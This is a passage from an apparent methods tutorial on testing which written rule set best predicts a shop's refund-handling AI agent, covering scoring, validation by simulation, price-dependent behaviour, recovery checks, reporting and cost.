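The discriminating cases settle the choice in favor of A, which scores 80% on them while B scores 20%. B's score is not separate evidence, because exactly one rule set is right about each response in these cases, so the two scores always add up to 100%. A also scores 80% on each of the two kinds of case, which rules out an agent that requires both a defect and a photo, accepts either one, or ignores the content.

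The log scores give the same ranking. The owner uses the selection requests to set the probability assigned to each prediction, which is 0.80 for A's predictions and 0.78 for B's. A's average log loss is then 0.50 nats per response on both sets of cases. B's is 0.52 on the logged requests but 1.26 on the discriminating cases, far worse than the 0.69 for a coin toss.

### Whether the winner is good enough

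A ranking shows only which theory on the list did best, and all of them could be poor. Lee and colleagues therefore suggest adding "bookend" models, one much simpler than the candidates and one much more flexible. For the refund agent, the simple one could always predict a grant, and the flexible one could be a program trained on the 400 earlier requests and every detail of each order. If the flexible program beat A, the agent's decisions would contain a pattern that A doesn't capture. Here it cannot beat A on the logged requests, because A is already at the ceiling. Neither the bookends nor the ceiling shows how A would do on kinds of request that the test left out.

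Validation looks for such failures. Wilson and Collins, in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, advise researchers to simulate behavior from the winning model and analyze it the same way as the real behavior. The simulation should reproduce the important patterns, including ones not used to fit the model. *Designing optimal behavioral experiments using machine learning* treats this as a complement to model comparison, since researchers can reject a model that fails to produce an effect, even if it won the comparison.

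One of Wilson and Collins's examples shows why a good fit is not enough. A simulated learner had to find out which of three actions earned a reward for each of three pictures, but it could not see the pictures. The researchers fitted a model that could see them. The model predicted this "blind" learner's choices better than it predicted the choices of a learner that could see the pictures, because the blind learner behaved less randomly. But when they ran the fitted model on the task, it learned far more than the blind learner had, which showed that the model was wrong.

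To simulate data from A, a program generates A's predicted decision for each request with probability 0.8, and the opposite decision otherwise. It does this ten times per request, to match the real data, and repeats the whole simulation 1,000 times to show how much the results vary by chance. The owner then compares the simulated and real data on patterns that played no part in writing or choosing the rules, such as how often the agent grants requests in long and short messages, or from new and returning customers. Prystawski and colleagues had AUTO-PSYCH's critic agent propose eight such checks at a time and report differences that were significant at the 5% level. If the eight checks were independent, a correct theory would fail at least one about a third of the time (1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.34), so a single failed check is a reason to investigate the theory rather than discard it.

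A passes these checks on the logged requests. But none of the logged orders cost more than $150, and the shop is about to sell furniture, so the owner writes 40 new defect complaints, eight at each of five prices, and runs each one ten times.

| Price of order | Refunds granted, simulated from A | Refunds granted by the agent |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | 80% | 81% |
| $50 | 80% | 79% |
| $100 | 80% | 80% |
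| $250 | 80% | 22% |
| $500 | 80% | 19% |

In 95% of the simulations, the figure at any one price falls between about 71% and 89%, so chance cannot explain the drop. Theory A still describes how the agent handles cheap orders, but not expensive ones.

### A new rule needs new requests

Under rule set D, the obvious repair, the agent grants a refund when the customer reports a defect, unless the order costs more than $200. D fits all 40 complaints, but the owner wrote it after seeing them. Lee and colleagues allow data to inspire a new model if researchers then test it on independent data.

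Other rules fit the same 40 complaints. If every order above $200 was for furniture, the agent might be refusing refunds on furniture, whatever it costs. A language model can easily suggest such alternatives. Karvonen and colleagues took four published cases in which researchers had traced an odd behavior to its cause with the help of a tool that reads a model's internal activity. They gave two older Claude models only a description of each behavior and asked for possible causes. In every case, both models named the published cause among their first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. Four cases are few, but they suggest that thinking of a plausible explanation is often easier than finding out which one is right.

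The owner therefore writes 40 more defect complaints, ten each about cheap furniture, expensive furniture, cheap kettles and expensive coffee machines. D scores 80%. A and the furniture rule each score 50%, because each correctly predicts the agent's usual decision on only half of the requests. The owner can now replace A with D. The $200 limit is still a guess, since the agent's behavior changes somewhere between $100 and $250. Finding the exact point would require testing orders priced in that range.

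### If the results had been different

A and B might have tied. If both scored about 50% on the discriminating cases, with a ceiling of 80%, the agent would be following neither, and the owner should look for a third rule. If they tied on the logged requests and the owner could not build discriminating cases, the test could not tell them apart. A small difference between scores is not enough to declare a tie. The owner can use an equivalence test, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* does, with a margin set in advance. If differences under 3 points don't matter, a 95% interval for the difference from −1 to 2 points supports calling the rule sets equally accurate, while one from −4 to 6 is inconclusive.

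Some ties between models hardly matter. In one of the human runs by Prystawski and colleagues, two models of how people judge coin flips were virtually tied. In the first model, each flip adds evidence that the sequence is random, while in the second, each streak of identical flips does. Both then reduce that evidence when the sequence looks unlike a typical random one. Their predictions and explanations were nearly identical, so a user could pick either.

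The readers might also have disagreed about A, as they did about C. If A beat B with both readers but scored 80% with one and 72% with the other, the ranking would stand, but the owner could not quote a single accuracy for A. If A won with one reader and B with the other, there would be no overall winner. The owner should then find the requests on which the readers differ and check whether they disagree about what the rule implies or about whether it applies at all. In the study by Clifford and colleagues, two models agreed on whether one of the original principles applied to a case 82.8% of the time, and a single model agreed with itself 87.0% of the time. If only one reader will ever use the rule set, such as a monitoring program built on a particular model, only that reader's result matters.

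If the recovery check had failed, with the procedure picking A for a copy of the agent told to follow B, the owner should have drawn no conclusion from the main results, however clear they looked. Wilson and Collins list bugs, uninformative experiments and an unsuitable method of comparison as possible causes of such a failure. Running the procedure on decisions generated by a program helps to locate the fault. If the procedure also fails on those, the problem lies in the readings, the cases or the scoring. If it succeeds, the copy of the agent may not have been following its instructions.

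Noise can also make recovery fail. Jagadish and colleagues replaced some of their simulated participants' choices with coin tosses and had a language model rate how closely the discovered theories matched the true mechanism, from 0 to 1. The average rating fell from 0.70 with no coin tosses to 0.60 with half of the choices replaced and 0.53 with three quarters replaced. Some unusual strategies also took 20 rounds of experiments to approximate instead of five. If a recovery study fails, more cases and more rounds may therefore help. If they don't, the owner should report that the method cannot separate these rule sets.

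Finally, different rules might have predicted best for different kinds of request. Suppose A scored 80% on household goods and B scored 80% on clothing. Overall, each might score about 50% on the discriminating cases, which would hide both results. These results would suggest a combined rule, in which defects decide requests about household goods and photos decide requests about clothing. The owner would need to test this rule on new requests of both kinds, because comparing two rule sets across 20 product categories will probably produce a few apparent reversals by chance.

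A single broader rule may also explain such a split. Jagadish and colleagues ended one run with two theories of how people choose between products that several experts have rated. In the first, people switch between following the most reliable expert and weighing all of them. In the second, everyone weighs the experts by their reliability raised to some power, and the power differs from person to person. A power near 0 makes all the experts count about equally, a power of 1 weights them in proportion to their reliability, and a large power makes almost everything depend on the best expert. People who seem to use different strategies could therefore be using the same one with different powers. Similarly, the refund agent might always ask whether the evidence is convincing, and find a photo more convincing for a torn shirt than for a kettle that won't heat. The owner could test this with a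 third kind of product, for which the combined rule makes no prediction.

The ten responses per request help here too. If the agent picks between A and B at random each time, it will grant a request about a torn shirt with no photo in about half of the ten runs, whereas if it always uses B for clothing, it will deny the request in most of them.

### What to report and what it costs

Other people can check such a comparison only if the owner reports more than the winner's score. A useful report contains:

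- The final wording of every rule set, who or what wrote it, and a log of the versions that the owner tried and dropped.
- The version of the target model, its instructions and its temperature.
- The readers, their prompts, how the owner combined their readings, and how often they agreed.
- The number of requests in each set, how the owner chose them, how many templates they came from, and the number of responses to each.
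- Every score with its standard error, next to the no-theory baseline and the noise ceiling, and the paired differences between rivals.
- The confusion matrix from the recovery study.
- The validation checks, including those that the winner failed, and the explanations that later tests ruled out.
- The data and the code.

The shop's comparison takes about 47,000 model calls. The agent accounts for 5,600 of them: 3,600 for the selection, final and discriminating requests, 1,200 for the two copies with known rules, and 800 for the two sets of 40 complaints. The readers account for the other 41,600, assuming three candidate wordings per rule set. At the prices Karvonen and colleagues give for Claude Opus ($5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens), the comparison would cost about $350 if each call used 500 input tokens and 200 output tokens.

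The owner can save most by cutting the readings. Taking three per request instead of ten would reduce the total to about 18,000 calls. Three readings are reasonable for clear rules such as A and B but risky for C. Collecting fewer responses from the agent would save less. In Miller's example, where questions range evenly from impossible to certain, four responses per question halve the variance of a score compared with one response. Ten reduce it by 60%, and no number can reduce it by more than two thirds. Four would often be enough to compare scores, but the owner also needs repeated responses to estimate the noise ceiling.
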